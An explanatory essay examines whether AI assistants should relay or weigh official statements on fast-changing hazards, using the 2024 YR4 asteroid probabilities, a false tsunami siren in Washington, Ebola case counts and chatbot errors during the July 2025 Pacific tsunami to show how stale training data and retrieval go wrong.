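# Should AI Assistants Defer to Official Sources on Fast-Moving Scientific Hazards?

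## Official sources, training data and the ways an assistant can answer

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language using large language models, each trained on a large body of text that ends at some date. People ask them about natural hazards and epidemics, such as whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, how strong an earthquake was or how far an outbreak has spread. The answers change within minutes, days or weeks. An official source is a body with a public mandate to monitor a hazard or warn of it, or the data feed that body publishes. An assistant that can look up the official statement can either give it as the answer or treat it as evidence and form its own view.

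Suppose that someone in Ilwaco, a town on the coast of Washington State, asked an assistant "Is the tsunami warning still in force?" on the evening of Sunday 29 November 2026. Sirens were sounding and cars had filled a hill in the town. Around 7 p.m., a magnitude 7.4 earthquake had struck off the Aleutian Islands, and the National Weather Service, the federal agency that runs the two US tsunami warning centres, had issued a warning for that area. It never issued one for Washington. According to OPB's *Washington Emergency Management takes blame for false tsunami siren* (2026), staff at the state's Emergency Management Division saw the warning and set off the coast's sirens before they had fully understood it.

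An assistant could reply in four ways. *Referring* means pointing the user to an official source, such as tsunami.gov or the county's emergency managers, without relaying its statement. This is hard to get wrong, but a person in a traffic jam would still have to find the bulletin and interpret it.

*Relaying* means reporting the official source's current statement, with the source's name and the time it was issued. Here the assistant would reply that the National Tsunami Warning Center's latest message contains no warning for Washington, and would give the time the message was sent.

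That reply is correct, but it will confuse anyone who can hear a siren. *Relaying with explanation* adds the context a user needs to understand it, in this case that states and communities control their own sirens. Dave Snider, the centre's warning coordinator, told reporters afterwards, "We are not pushing buttons that activate sirens."

An *independent answer* comes from the model's training, reasoning or calculation and does not rely on a current official statement. The assistant might reason that a magnitude 7.4 earthquake near the Aleutians is too small and too far away to flood Washington, which would have been right that night. The Washington Emergency Management Division's *United States Tsunami Alerting Analysis 2026* (2026) explains that only tsunami warnings, and no lower level of alert, trigger outdoor sirens. The assistant might just as easily apply this official rule to the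 sounding sirens and conclude that a warning was in force. That conclusion would follow logically from the rule, but it would have been false.

### Deference and weighing

Deference means giving the official source's current statement as the answer instead of the assistant's own assessment. An assistant that relays a cancellation and then advises the user to ignore it has not deferred. The rule "defer to the official source" does not always determine a single answer. In the Ilwaco case, the state agency responsible for the sirens also had a mandate to warn, so for a while that evening two official sources contradicted each other.

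Weighing means treating the official statement as strong evidence and combining it with other evidence. It usually leads to the same answer as deference, but the answers can differ when the other evidence is strong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds of a dangerous wave being on its way start out even. The warning centre then cancels its warning, which is 200 times more likely if the danger has passed than if it has not. The user adds that the sea is draining out of the harbour, which is 1,000 times more likely if a wave is coming than if it is not. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds of danger are 1 × 1/200 × 1,000, or five to one. An assistant that weighs the evidence would tell the user to run, while one that defers would reply that the centre has cancelled the warning.

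The ratios are hard to estimate. If the user may be joking or mistaken, the 1,000 might shrink to 20 and the odds of danger to one in ten, which would still be ample reason to move to high ground. Much of the philosophical dispute over deference is about whether an assistant can estimate such numbers well enough to act on them. In this case it doesn't have to, because the National Weather Service already advises people to treat a strong or long earthquake felt at the coast, a sudden rise or fall of the ocean, or a loud roar from the sea as a warning, and to move to safety without waiting for official instructions.

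An assistant that defers to an official source gives the user that source's current statement. Refusing to answer gives the user neither a statement nor a place to find one. Citing the source is not enough, because a reply can link to an official page while its content comes from the model's training or from a version of the page that is months old.

### How a model comes to hold old facts

A developer collects text, much of it from the web, up to a date called the training cutoff, after which the training data contains little or nothing. Training software runs the model over this text and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, so that the model gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. The developer then freezes the weights and releases the model, often months later, and people may go on using it for a year or more. The weights contain no information about events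 after the cutoff and only a little about events shortly before it, because people write most of the text about an event some time after it happens.

An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo shows how quickly a model's stored figures can become outdated. The cause is Bundibugyo virus, one of several viruses behind the disease. The World Health Organization (WHO) reported 2,124 confirmed cases in the country and 828 deaths as of 15 July 2026 in *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). WHO's count rose to 7,890 cases and 3,799 deaths by 23 September, and to 11,613 cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November. At best, a model with a mid-July cutoff would have a case count that was too low by a factor of more than five in November. The share of confirmed cases ending in death had also risen from 39% to 49%. The other African country in the July update was Uganda, but in November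 the others were Kenya and Nigeria. A model trained on text from before the spring of 2026 would have no information about the outbreak and might reply that there was none.

The wording of such an answer does not show how old its information is. For *Large Language Models as Information Sources*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) held six focus groups with ten public health professionals and ten members of the public, and showed them answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI Overview. The resulting list of types of poor information includes outdated conclusions, and one professional objected that the companies' data is "not reflective of what's happening right now". The researchers also noted that the models' formal style can sound authoritative and that users often cannot trace where a statement came from. The study shows that people who work in public health expect outdated answers, but it is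 too small to show how often models give them. The groups also discussed vaccines, opioid addiction and partner violence, where information changes more slowly than it does during a tsunami.

### Retrieval and where it can fail

Retrieval means fetching documents or data when a question is asked and giving them to the model to answer from, without changing its weights. The process has several steps, and each can go wrong. The assistant first decides whether the question needs a search. If so, it writes a query or contacts a data feed, and a search engine or server returns pages. Software then adds their text to the model's input alongside the user's question, and the model writes a reply from both.

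The assistant may answer without searching. The model can always produce a fluent reply from its weights, and it cannot tell just from a question about a warning "still in force" that its weights contain nothing on the subject.

An assistant's search may return the wrong page, sometimes from the right agency. The National Weather Service's *Tsunami Warning Center Operations* (2022) sets out the rules for the two US centres. An assistant can't rely on a message from the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Honolulu to answer a question about Ilwaco, Washington, because the National Tsunami Warning Center in Palmer, Alaska, covers that state. In messages for foreign coasts, the Honolulu centre uses "tsunami threat" instead of "warning" to avoid confusion with alerts from each country's own authorities. An assistant that finds no "warning" for Chile in such a message could be badly wrong to conclude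 that Chile has none.

An assistant may use an old copy of the right page. The European Space Agency's *Risk List*, which catalogues every object with a calculated chance above zero of hitting the Earth, had 2,203 asteroids on 5 November 2026, 2,215 on 16 November and 2,219 on 30 November. Each count was correct at the time printed beside it. An asteroid count that is off by sixteen harms nobody, but a tsunami bulletin that is even three hours old could be dangerous.

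Finally, the model may misread a page that is both correct and current. The staff in Washington made this mistake when they promptly received a genuine warning but thought it called for sirens on a coast it did not cover. A reader of the asteroid list could make a milder mistake by taking its more than 2,200 entries for that many likely impacts. The object at the top of the list on 5 November had a 1 in 6,024 chance of striking on 1 May 2027. The model may also stick to its training when a retrieved page contradicts it. Researchers have studied such knowledge conflicts in experiments.

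### How fast the facts change

Earthquake figures change fastest. The US Geological Survey (USGS) posts a Californian earthquake 2.5 minutes after it happens, on average, according to its *FAQs*. For large earthquakes abroad, the first estimate takes about 20 minutes. In some regions, software publishes the first magnitude before a person has checked it, and the figure may change within minutes. For significant earthquakes, USGS describes further revisions within a few hours, when most of the data is in, and after days or weeks, when analysts prepare the permanent catalogue. Part of the delay is physical, because some of the seismic waves that analysts use take more than an hour to reach distant stations.

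According to National Weather Service rules, the first tsunami message is usually based only on the earthquake's preliminary location, depth and magnitude, because the warning centres have no other data in the first few minutes. They normally send further messages every 30 to 60 minutes, though the gap may grow to two hours in a long event. A copy of a bulletin can therefore be out of date within an hour.

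The rules also make it risky to answer "Is the warning still in force?" with only a yes or no. A warning means the centre expects or has observed waves over one metre, or does not yet know the impact. If the forecast drops to between 0.3 and 1 metre, the centre downgrades the warning to an advisory, which tells people to stay out of the water and away from the beach. It cancels the alert only when waves are below 0.3 metres and diminishing in most of the places it monitors. After a downgrade, "no" would be true, but someone told only that might go down to the harbour while the advisory is still in force.

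Asteroid figures usually change over hours or days, as telescopes supply more observations and analysts refit the orbit to all the available data. NASA JPL's *Asteroid Watch* describes a faster system, Scout, which checks brand-new, unconfirmed detections for a possible imminent impact. International outbreak counts change more slowly than asteroid figures. WHO's updates on the Ebola outbreak in September and November came about two weeks apart, although national authorities were reporting new cases daily.

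Some information stays the same while a hazard's figures change, including the reasons an earthquake's magnitude is revised, the reason an impact probability moves with new observations, and the advice to leave the shore after strong shaking. An assistant can explain these from training with little risk, and in an emergency the advice may be more useful than the latest figure. Information that seems stable can still change, though. In 2021 the National Weather Service announced that it would drop the term "advisory" from its alerts. According to the Washington Emergency Management Division, coastal states objected because without that level, even waves too small to require evacuation would set off phones and sirens. The tsunami advisory was still in use in 2026, but an assistant's account of the alert levels could one day become outdated, as its case counts do.

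### Who is responsible for what

Several bodies usually share responsibility for one hazard, so an assistant has to find the one responsible for what the user is asking about. For example, the warning centre decides whether a tsunami warning stays in effect, but emergency managers decide on evacuations. Many countries have their own tsunami centres. *Current Warnings*, a directory on a University of Hawaii server, lists those of France, Greece, Turkey, Italy and Portugal.

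| Hazard | Official source | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | National Earthquake Information Center (USGS) | Location and magnitude of significant earthquakes worldwide |
| Tsunamis | National Tsunami Warning Center, Alaska | Alerts for Canada and every US state except Hawaii |
| Tsunamis | Pacific Tsunami Warning Center, Hawaii | Alerts for Hawaii, US Pacific territories, Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands; advice to authorities in other Pacific and Caribbean countries |
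| Tsunamis | National centres elsewhere | Alerts for their own coasts |
| Tsunamis | State and local emergency managers (US) | Evacuations and sirens |
| Asteroids | Minor Planet Center | Worldwide clearing house for position measurements |
| Asteroids | NASA's Center for Near Earth Object Studies; ESA's Near-Earth Objects Coordination Centre; NEODyS | Orbits and impact probabilities |
| Asteroids | International Asteroid Warning Network | Warnings of a possible impact |
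| Outbreaks | National health authorities | Case reports from their own territory |
| Outbreaks | WHO | International updates; declaration of international health emergencies |

What an official source covers can matter as much as who publishes it. USGS's *National Earthquake Information Center (NEIC)* gives the thresholds for a rapid report as magnitude 3 in the eastern United States, 4 in the western states and 5 in most of the world. Smaller earthquakes may take up to ten weeks to enter the catalogue, so a missing entry does not prove that no earthquake happened. WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* covers confirmed emergencies and events of potential concern, so it leaves out many local outbreaks.

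The three asteroid computing centres in the table check one another by independently verifying impact probabilities, as Global Challenges Foundation's *Near Earth Asteroids* describes. If the probability exceeds 1% for an object that astronomers estimate to be larger than 10 metres, the warning network, IAWN, issues a warning, and the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs passes it on to member states.

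## Asteroid 2024 YR4: an impact probability that rose and then vanished

The International Asteroid Warning Network issued its first warning outside an exercise on 29 January 2025, for an asteroid called 2024 YR4. It estimated a 1.3% chance that the asteroid would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. NASA's estimate rose to 3.1% on 18 February and had fallen to 0.004% by 24 February. In those weeks, an assistant could answer correctly only by looking up the latest official figure, and the figures from the three official centres differed slightly.

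### From discovery to all-clear

*Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination* (Borzych, 2025) reconstructs the case from 36 interviews and about 900 emails. Borzych, a US Air Force colonel, was on a fellowship at NASA's planetary defence office, which commissioned the review and had led much of the work it covers. That is a reason to be wary of the review's praise, but readers can check most of its figures against those of the other centres.

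Astronomers with the ATLAS survey in Chile discovered the asteroid on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed the Earth at about twice the Moon's distance. It was already getting fainter as it moved away. NASA, ESA and the Italian service NEODyS all calculated an impact probability of about 0.05%. Their estimates rose through January, and by the 27th all three were above 1%.

*Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports that moonlight then stopped observations from 9 to 15 February. When astronomers could see the asteroid again, they needed larger telescopes to measure it well. On 18 February NASA's analysts added two new position measurements and got an impact probability of 3.1%. Further measurements that evening pointed to 2.5%. Sky at Night Magazine's *Phew! 'City killer' asteroid won't hit our Moon after all* records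 a probability of 1.5% on 19 February and 0.28% on 20 February. Two days after the peak, a saved copy of NASA's 3.1% figure was too high by a factor of eleven.

At its February meeting, IAWN (2025) decided to send an "all clear" once the impact probability dropped below 1%. It did so on 24 February, when the probability was 0.004%. The centres formally excluded a 2032 impact on 8 March (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025, *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action*). If a user had asked on 1 March whether astronomers had ruled out an impact, the accurate answer would have been that they very nearly had.

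### Why the probability rises before it falls

Telescope measurements always contain small errors, so many slightly different orbits fit them. By mid-February 2025, astronomers knew the asteroid's speed to within about 0.3 metres per second. Kennedy (2025) explains in *Asteroid Institute Analyzes 2024 YR4 Impact Risk* that even this small uncertainty spread its possible positions in 2032 over more than 340,000 km. These positions lie roughly along a line because the main unknown is how far along its path the asteroid will be. The impact probability is roughly the share of that line that the Earth covers.

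For a simplified example, take the Earth to be 13,000 km wide and treat every position on the line as equally likely.

- If the line is 1,300,000 km long and the Earth lies on it, the probability is 13,000 ÷ 1,300,000, or 1%.
- New observations shorten the line to 420,000 km. If the Earth still lies on it, the probability is 13,000 ÷ 420,000, or 3.1%.
- Further observations shorten the line again, and it no longer reaches the Earth. The probability is zero.

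The asteroid stays on the same course throughout. The probability rises at the second step because astronomers have ruled out many positions in which it would have missed.

The positions are not equally likely, because the orbits that fit best cluster in one part of the line. The Earth's gravity also pulls in some objects that would otherwise just miss. For an asteroid that approaches at 13 km per second and would hit at 17, this makes the Earth about 30% wider as a target (17 ÷ 13 ≈ 1.3). Kennedy's figures show how much the clustering can matter. Dividing the Earth's width by 340,000 km gives 3.8%, but the Asteroid Institute, a private research group, got 2.1% by testing sampled orbits one by one. Presumably the Earth lay to one side of the cluster, where fewer possible orbits passed.

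NASA's analysts expected the rise. In mid-January Davide Farnocchia, who calculates orbits at NASA's centre, estimated a 70% chance that the impact probability would pass 1%. On 4 February he told IAWN that the figure would probably fall below 0.1% before the asteroid faded from view, but could exceed 20% in the worst case (Farnocchia, *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, 2025). NASA also told the public in a post that month that further observations might rule out an impact or push the probability higher (NASA, *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat*, 2025).

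The 3.1% figure already allows for the likely fall to zero. If the calculation is sound, the probability will eventually drop to zero in about 97 out of 100 such cases and climb to 100% in the other three. An assistant that knows this pattern would therefore be wrong to tell users that such figures always fall to zero, or that 3.1% means nothing. Farnocchia recognized both the likely fall and the remaining risk. Lee Billings, a science journalist at *Scientific American*, quoted his view that further observations were "likely to rule out the possible impact" and that serious talk of deflecting the asteroid was premature. Billings added that preventive measures might be in order if the forecast was still bad when the asteroid faded from view.

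### The Torino Scale

News reports often gave the asteroid's level on the Torino Scale alongside its impact probability. The scale rates a possible impact from 0 to 10 based on its probability and the object's size. Level 3 means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction, and it merits attention from the public and officials if the encounter is less than ten years away. At level 10, a collision is certain and likely to devastate the planet.

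2024 YR4 ranked below the asteroid Apophis because it is smaller, at about 60 metres across compared with about 335. Apophis reached level 4 on the Torino scale in 2004 with a peak impact probability of only 2.7%.

*2024 YR4* (Deen and Lam, 2026) explains that level 0 on the Torino scale covers objects with no chance of impact, objects under about 20 metres whatever their probability, and larger objects with a small enough chance. The Planetary Society's *Should you be worried about Asteroid 2024 YR4?* defines it only as "no chance of impact". Yet most of the asteroids on ESA's risk list, which all have some chance of hitting the Earth, rank at 0. An assistant would therefore be wrong to translate "Torino 0" as "it can't hit us", though the mistake would usually do no harm.

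### The Moon

In March 2025, the line of possible positions no longer reached the Earth, but part of it still crossed the Moon. NASA's centre calculated a 3.8% chance of a lunar impact on the same date in 2032. In May, the James Webb Space Telescope took one last, very faint image, and the chance rose to 4.3%. The asteroid then became too faint to see. NASA and IAWN had told the public that it would next be observable around June 2028, and Universe Today's *Will YR4 Hit the Moon?* told readers they would have to wait.

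Astronomers didn't have to wait that long, because they found two short windows in February 2026 when Webb might detect the asteroid against stars with precisely known positions, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team took images on 18 and 26 February. Three groups within the team measured the asteroid's positions separately, using different methods, and their results agreed. The new orbit was 32 times more precise and has the asteroid passing 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, give or take 800 km. It also ruled out a remaining slim chance of an Earth impact in 2047 and any other Earth impact for the next hundred years.

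### What a model would answer from training alone

The table shows how a model without retrieval would answer with three different training cutoffs, assuming it learned the latest news before each.

| Training data ends | Answer from training | Correct in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Early February 2025 | A chance of 1% to 2% of hitting the Earth in 2032; Torino level 3 | No |
| Mid-2025 | It will miss the Earth; about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon; no new observations until 2028 | Right about the Earth, wrong about the Moon and 2028 |
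| April 2026 | It will miss both the Earth and the Moon | Yes |

Errors from a model with a mid-2025 cutoff would be hard to notice because its answer is detailed and mostly right. The answer also includes the claim that no telescope could see the asteroid until 2028, which implies that no newer data could exist. An assistant relying on that claim might well not search for updates.

Even a model with an April 2026 cutoff might wrongly say that 2024 YR4 could hit the Moon. The news that the asteroid would miss was out by 5 March, when The Watchers' *JWST observations eliminate lunar impact probability of asteroid 2024 YR4 in 2032* (2026) appeared. People had only a few weeks before the cutoff to write about the miss, after most of a year of articles giving a 4% chance of lunar impact.

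Retrieval helps only if the assistant checks dates, because the old pages are still online. The Asteroid Institute's page gives three different answers. A note added later at the top says the asteroid no longer poses a significant risk, a picture caption gives 150 hits among 10,000 sampled orbits (1.5%), and the main text gives 2.1%. IFLScience's *Chances of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth in 2032 just climbed* (2025) reported a rise to 1.8% and then, in an update, to 2.3%. Its web address leaves out the decimal point and reads "18 percent", which a model that skimmed search results could repeat.

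### When official sources disagree

NASA, ESA and NEODyS worked from the same observations and published different results.

| Date | NASA | ESA | NEODyS |
|---|---|---|---|
| First days after discovery | Torino 0 | Torino 1 | Torino 1 |
| About 21 January 2025 | 0.5% | 0.99% | 0.89% |
| 18 February 2025 | 3.1% | 2.8% | 2.3% |

In the first disagreement, the centres' probabilities were within 20% of each other but fell on either side of the boundary between two levels. NASA moved to level 1 on 29 December, after more observations. An assistant that reported only the levels would have made the disagreement seem larger than it was.

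In late January, ESA's estimate of the impact probability was almost twice NASA's. The centres' analysts met on 22 January to find out why. Farnocchia's slides attribute the gap to differences in how the centres weighted each observation, rejected outliers and handled errors in recorded times. At a second meeting the next day, the analysts agreed that small differences were acceptable but that the 1% mark "should be crossed at the same time". All three centres' estimates crossed it on 27 January.

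That agreement spared the public a few days of one agency rating the asteroid at level 3 while another rated it at level 1. It also means an assistant shouldn't treat the three results as independent confirmations. The centres kept their own methods, but they used the same telescope data and compared notes on which measurements to trust. If those measurements had shared an error, all three results could have been wrong.

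An assistant can best report such a spread by giving each centre's figure and the date, then explaining what the figures have in common. On 18 February 2025 it could have written, "NASA puts the chance of an impact in 2032 at 3.1%, ESA at 2.8% and NEODyS at 2.3%. All three mean that the asteroid will very probably miss." It might add that the centres weigh the same observations differently and that the figures could change within a day. ESA gave its partners similar advice during the alert, suggesting they point out that an impact chance of about 1% also means a chance of about 99% that the asteroid will miss.

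If a user wants a single number, an assistant can give one centre's figure, name the centre, and take later updates from the same centre. It should not average the centres' figures, because no official source would have published the result. It also should not switch between centres during a conversation. If it gave NASA's 3.1% in the morning and ESA's 2.8% in the afternoon, the user would think the danger had fallen when nothing had changed.

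Some differences between official estimates aren't worth mentioning unless the user asks. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) gives the impact probability on 25 February as 0.001%. NASA's figure the day before was four times as high, at 0.004%, but nobody would act differently because of that difference.

### Weak points on the official side

On 8 January 2025 a windstorm and wildfires closed the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, which houses NASA's centre. The laboratory shut down its servers for the first time in decades, and most of the centre's orbit analysts had to evacuate. Farnocchia kept working on the asteroid from home in Idaho, while a colleague in New Mexico helped restore the systems. The buildings reopened in stages between 21 and 27 January, as the impact probability was approaching 1%.

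During the outage, an assistant connected only to NASA's data would have received an error message or, worse, a stored copy with no sign of its age. ESA and NEODyS were still calculating, and Farnocchia later said that one benefit of having several centres is protection against one going offline. If an assistant can't reach its usual official source, it can give the figure from another and name that source.

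NASA's approval process also slowed communication with the public. Its automated monitoring system, Sentry, posted each new probability on a public page, but any summary for the public needed approval from higher up in the agency. All three centres put the impact probability above 1% on 27 January, and NASA published its first blog post about the asteroid on 29 January. ESA published more, and somewhat earlier, so a few news outlets wrongly thought NASA was not engaged. Borzych judged that the effort to present a unified account delayed information by a few days at most. NASA's centre has since suggested approving basic facts, such as the current probability and the Torino level, in advance.

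For those two days, an assistant that read Sentry's page would have had newer information than one that relied on NASA's announcements. The centres verify a result this important with one another before posting it, so the page was not raw output. The page didn't explain why the probability was rising, but a model can do so from its training.

NASA also chose not to publish a map of possible impact sites. Its officials reasoned that, with an impact probability of around 1%, a map of places on Earth would leave out the far larger region of space through which the asteroid could pass safely. An amateur scientist posted a map online that was based on correct data and fairly accurate at the time. According to Marco Micheli, an astronomer at ESA's centre, a newspaper then redrew the map, adding several countries to the path, and some minor newspapers spread the false version.

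This is a hard case for an assistant that defers to official sources. Someone might reasonably have asked whether their country was in the asteroid's path, but there was no detailed official map to relay, and a search could easily have found the newspapers' version. NASA's caution was reasonable, but it meant that the detailed maps people could find came from worse sources. The assistant could have reported that NASA had not published a specific impact path and explained why. The amateur's original map would have been a better guide than the newspapers' copies, but an assistant would have had trouble telling them apart.

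### Could an assistant calculate the probability itself?

De Wit and colleagues give the asteroid's expected position in 2032 along one axis of a plane through the Earth. The last orbit from 2025 put it 269,000 km from the Earth's centre along that axis, with a standard deviation of 23,000 km. The asteroid would have hit the Moon at any position between 257,870 and 260,500 km. A bell curve with that centre and spread has 4.2% of its area in that range, close to the official 4.3% chance of impact. The 2026 orbit gives 280,610 km with a standard deviation of 720 km, which puts the nearest impact position 28 standard deviations away and makes the chance effectively zero.

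An assistant can do that arithmetic in seconds, but it starts from the official orbit and error estimate, so the result is only as current as those inputs. An independent answer has to start from the telescope measurements.

Outsiders can also estimate the impact probability, as the Asteroid Institute did. Its engineers used open-source software to fit an orbit to the public observations, or started from the orbit that NASA or ESA had published. They sampled about 100,000 slightly different orbits that also fitted the observations, moved each forward to 2032 under the gravity of the Sun, Moon, planets and largest asteroids, and counted how many hit the Earth. Their estimate of 2.1% on 14 February was close to NASA's 2.3% on 6 February. With that many samples, the random sampling error would be only about 0.05 percentage points. An assistant that can run code could follow the same steps. Kennedy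 still sent readers to NASA's and ESA's lists for the official figure.

The difficult part of calculating an orbit is deciding how much to trust each measurement. Orbit software finds the path that minimises the sum of the squared errors, after dividing each error by the uncertainty the analyst assigns to that measurement. Halving the assigned uncertainty gives a measurement four times the weight. Vavilov, Liu and Hestroffer (2025), in *Reweighting the Observations*, stress that an orbit's reliability depends strongly on these weights. Different weights are how three expert centres could calculate impact probabilities ranging from 0.5% to 0.99% for the same asteroid in January.

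Analysts had to make many judgments about the public data on 2024 YR4. Observers at 63 stations reported 504 observations. About a fifth of the data came in an old format that couldn't record uncertainties, and analysts gave some of these measurements less weight even when they may have been good. They excluded others because the observers had measured positions against outdated star catalogues. Some observers sent in corrected measurements or asked for old ones to be deleted, but the Minor Planet Center was not set up for immediate deletions and had to replace them by hand. A program that downloaded the data before the Center replaced them could have used measurements that the observers had withdrawn.

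Some of the knowledge behind these decisions was never in the files. Analysts and observers also talked by email, phone and private chat. Fenucci (2025), in *Advancing orbit determination and impact monitoring with ADES and high-precision astrometry*, notes that the centres often still rely on statistical models of the errors or on manual intervention. Fenucci, who works at ESA's centre, also recalculated how the probability would have changed under three assumptions about the errors. An assistant could do something similar and report a range, which would be more honest than a single figure, but the user still couldn't tell whether its assumptions were sensible.

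Old images offered the biggest gains and risks, because a single reliable position from years before the discovery would have greatly shortened the line of possible positions, while a false one could have ruined the orbit. Someone proposed a match in an image from 2018, but analysts rejected it because the asteroid would have been far too faint for that telescope. The Asteroid Institute's software found matches from 2016 that were too bright to be the asteroid. Astronomers in Arizona also had images from September 2016 that covered the region where an asteroid on course for the Earth would have been, and they saw nothing there. Micheli and colleagues explain that this didn't rule out an impact, because the asteroid would have been so close to the telescope's detection limit that it might have been there unseen. A program that took the empty images as proof would have reached the right conclusion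 from inadequate evidence.

In one instance, two independent researchers got ahead of the agencies. Sam Deen and Derek Lam searched 2016 images from a Californian telescope and found a series of faint streaks where the asteroid could have been. If the streaks were real, the asteroid would pass 22,001 ± 49 km from the Moon's centre, and a collision was impossible. They posted this at the end of February 2026, a few days before the official all-clear. The Webb result of 22,900 ± 800 km is consistent with theirs. Such close agreement is unlikely to be luck, because the earlier uncertainty was tens of thousands of kilometres.

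An assistant could have reported Deen and Lam's work but could not have repeated it from public data, because the survey team had given them unreleased images. In those few days, the published chance of a lunar impact was still 4%, and Deen and Lam presented their detection as needing confirmation. The best reply would have given the 4% with its date and added that two independent researchers had found possible evidence that the asteroid would miss the Moon.

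## The July 2025 Pacific tsunami warnings: assistants that said the alert was over

On 29 July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula sent a tsunami across the Pacific. Hawaii was under a tsunami warning for almost eight hours and then an advisory for another ten. That evening Grok, the chatbot on the social media site X, wrongly told users that the alerts were over, as Beaty (2025) recounts in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*.

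Beaty's article covers AI misinformation in natural disasters, wars and nuclear crises, and mentions Grok in only one sentence. It doesn't quote the chatbot's replies, give their times or identify the coasts they concerned. The official record is still detailed enough to test the claim.

### The official timeline for Hawaii

The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center (2025) sent Hawaii's emergency managers 20 numbered messages about the tsunami. The first came at 1:33 p.m. local time, eight minutes after the earthquake, and announced a tsunami watch. According to the Californian broadcaster KQED, a watch means a tsunami may reach the area and people should prepare to act.

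| Hawaii time | Official status | Correct answer to "Is it over?" |
|---|---|---|
| 1:33 p.m. | Watch; first wave expected at 7:17 p.m. | No |
| 2:43 p.m. | Warning | No |
| 3:51, 5:10 and 6:39 p.m. | Warning continues | No |
| 8:00, 8:25 and 9:27 p.m. | Warning continues; waves arriving | No |
| 10:38 p.m. | Downgrade to advisory | No; stay out of the water |
| 8:58 a.m., 30 July | Advisory ends | Yes, though strong currents may persist |

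The first message put the earthquake at magnitude 8.0. The centre raised that to 8.7 by 2:17 p.m. and to 8.8 by 8 p.m. A magnitude 8.8 earthquake releases about 16 times as much energy as a magnitude 8.0 one (10^(1.5 × 0.8) ≈ 16), so an assistant relying on a saved copy of the first message would have badly understated the earthquake. From 2:43 p.m. it would also have given the wrong alert level.

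The first waves reached Hawaii at about 7:10 p.m., according to *PTWC Response as a US TWC* (McCreery), a timeline by the centre's director. The highest gauge reading in the state was 1.74 metres above normal sea level, at Kahului on Maui at 8:09 p.m., well over the one-metre threshold for a warning. The full swing from crest to trough was larger. Maui Now's *"All Clear" on Maui* (2025) reports that the water at Kahului dropped by 15 feet (about 4.6 metres).

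The centre promised new messages "hourly or sooner", but 89 minutes passed between its messages at 5:10 and 6:39 p.m. An assistant that took this silence to mean the danger had passed would have been wrong, because the first wave was still half an hour away.

After the downgrade at 10:38 p.m., it was up to the counties to decide what people should do. At 10:50 p.m., Kauai Emergency Management Agency's *10:50 P.M., July 29, County of Kaua'i, Tsunami Warning Downgraded* (2025) told evacuees not to return yet. A minute later, Honolulu Department of Emergency Management's *10:45 PM UPDATE* (2025) told evacuees they could go home. Both agencies were responding to the same message. An assistant that relayed only the downgrade would have been accurate on both islands, but a user on Kauai might have gone home too early.

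### Testing Grok's claim

The Honolulu centre had alerts in force that night for three US areas, which were Hawaii, American Samoa, and Guam with the Northern Marianas. It first cancelled one of them at 10:39 p.m. Hawaii time, for Guam and the Northern Marianas. If Grok told a user before then that the centre had cancelled any of these alerts, it was wrong. After 10:38 p.m., Grok could correctly have said that Hawaii's warning was no longer in force, but not that the alert was over.

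Beaty's account does not show how many people received the false answer, or report that anyone went back to the shore because of it. Some users may have received correct answers to the same question at nearly the same time, because chatbots usually choose their words with some randomness and search results change from minute to minute. A developer who asks an assistant once whether a warning is still in force, and gets the right answer, has learned little about what the next user will get.

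### Where a false cancellation can come from

There are several ways an assistant could produce this error, and they call for different remedies.

The training data of any model running that evening could not have included an earthquake from that afternoon, so a model answering from training alone might deny that the earthquake had happened. Something similar happened in September 2025, after a gunman killed the activist Charlie Kirk at a Utah university. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1205*, Grok and Perplexity, an AI search engine, reportedly said that Kirk was alive. Training could also make a model more likely to say that an alert had been cancelled, because almost every tsunami alert in its training data had ended by the time the developer collected the text, and accounts of those alerts usually end with a cancellation. This explanation is plausible but hard to test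 from outside the company.

Hawaii had had a similar but smaller emergency ten days earlier. On 19 July, after a magnitude 7.4 earthquake that was also off Kamchatka, the same centre issued a tsunami watch for Hawaii at 9:03 p.m. and cancelled it at 9:42 p.m., as IBTimes UK's *Tsunami, Earthquake Warning In Hawaii Called Off* reports. An assistant that searched on 29 July for news of a cancelled tsunami alert in Hawaii could easily have found an article like this one, whose headline alone seems to confirm that the alert was over.

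Checking the date would prevent that mistake, but dates can be confusing. The earlier earthquake happened on 19 July Hawaii time and 20 July in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the standard scientists use. Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2025), a Californian group, places it four days after a 16 July alert, which means 20 July. A picture caption in Beaty's article dates the main alert to 29 June, a month too early.

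An assistant that wrongly said the alert was over may have read a message meant for another place. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center sent separate series of messages for Hawaii, Guam and American Samoa, and another for foreign coasts. In that last series, *TSUNAMI MESSAGE NUMBER 1* (Pacific Tsunami Warning Center, 2025) directed readers in Hawaii to the messages written for them. The Guam cancellation went out 74 seconds after Hawaii's downgrade, so an assistant looking for the centre's latest message at 10:40 p.m. could have found a genuine, current cancellation for an island 6,000 km away. This can't explain a false answer from earlier in the evening, unless the assistant had found an announcement from another country's authorities.

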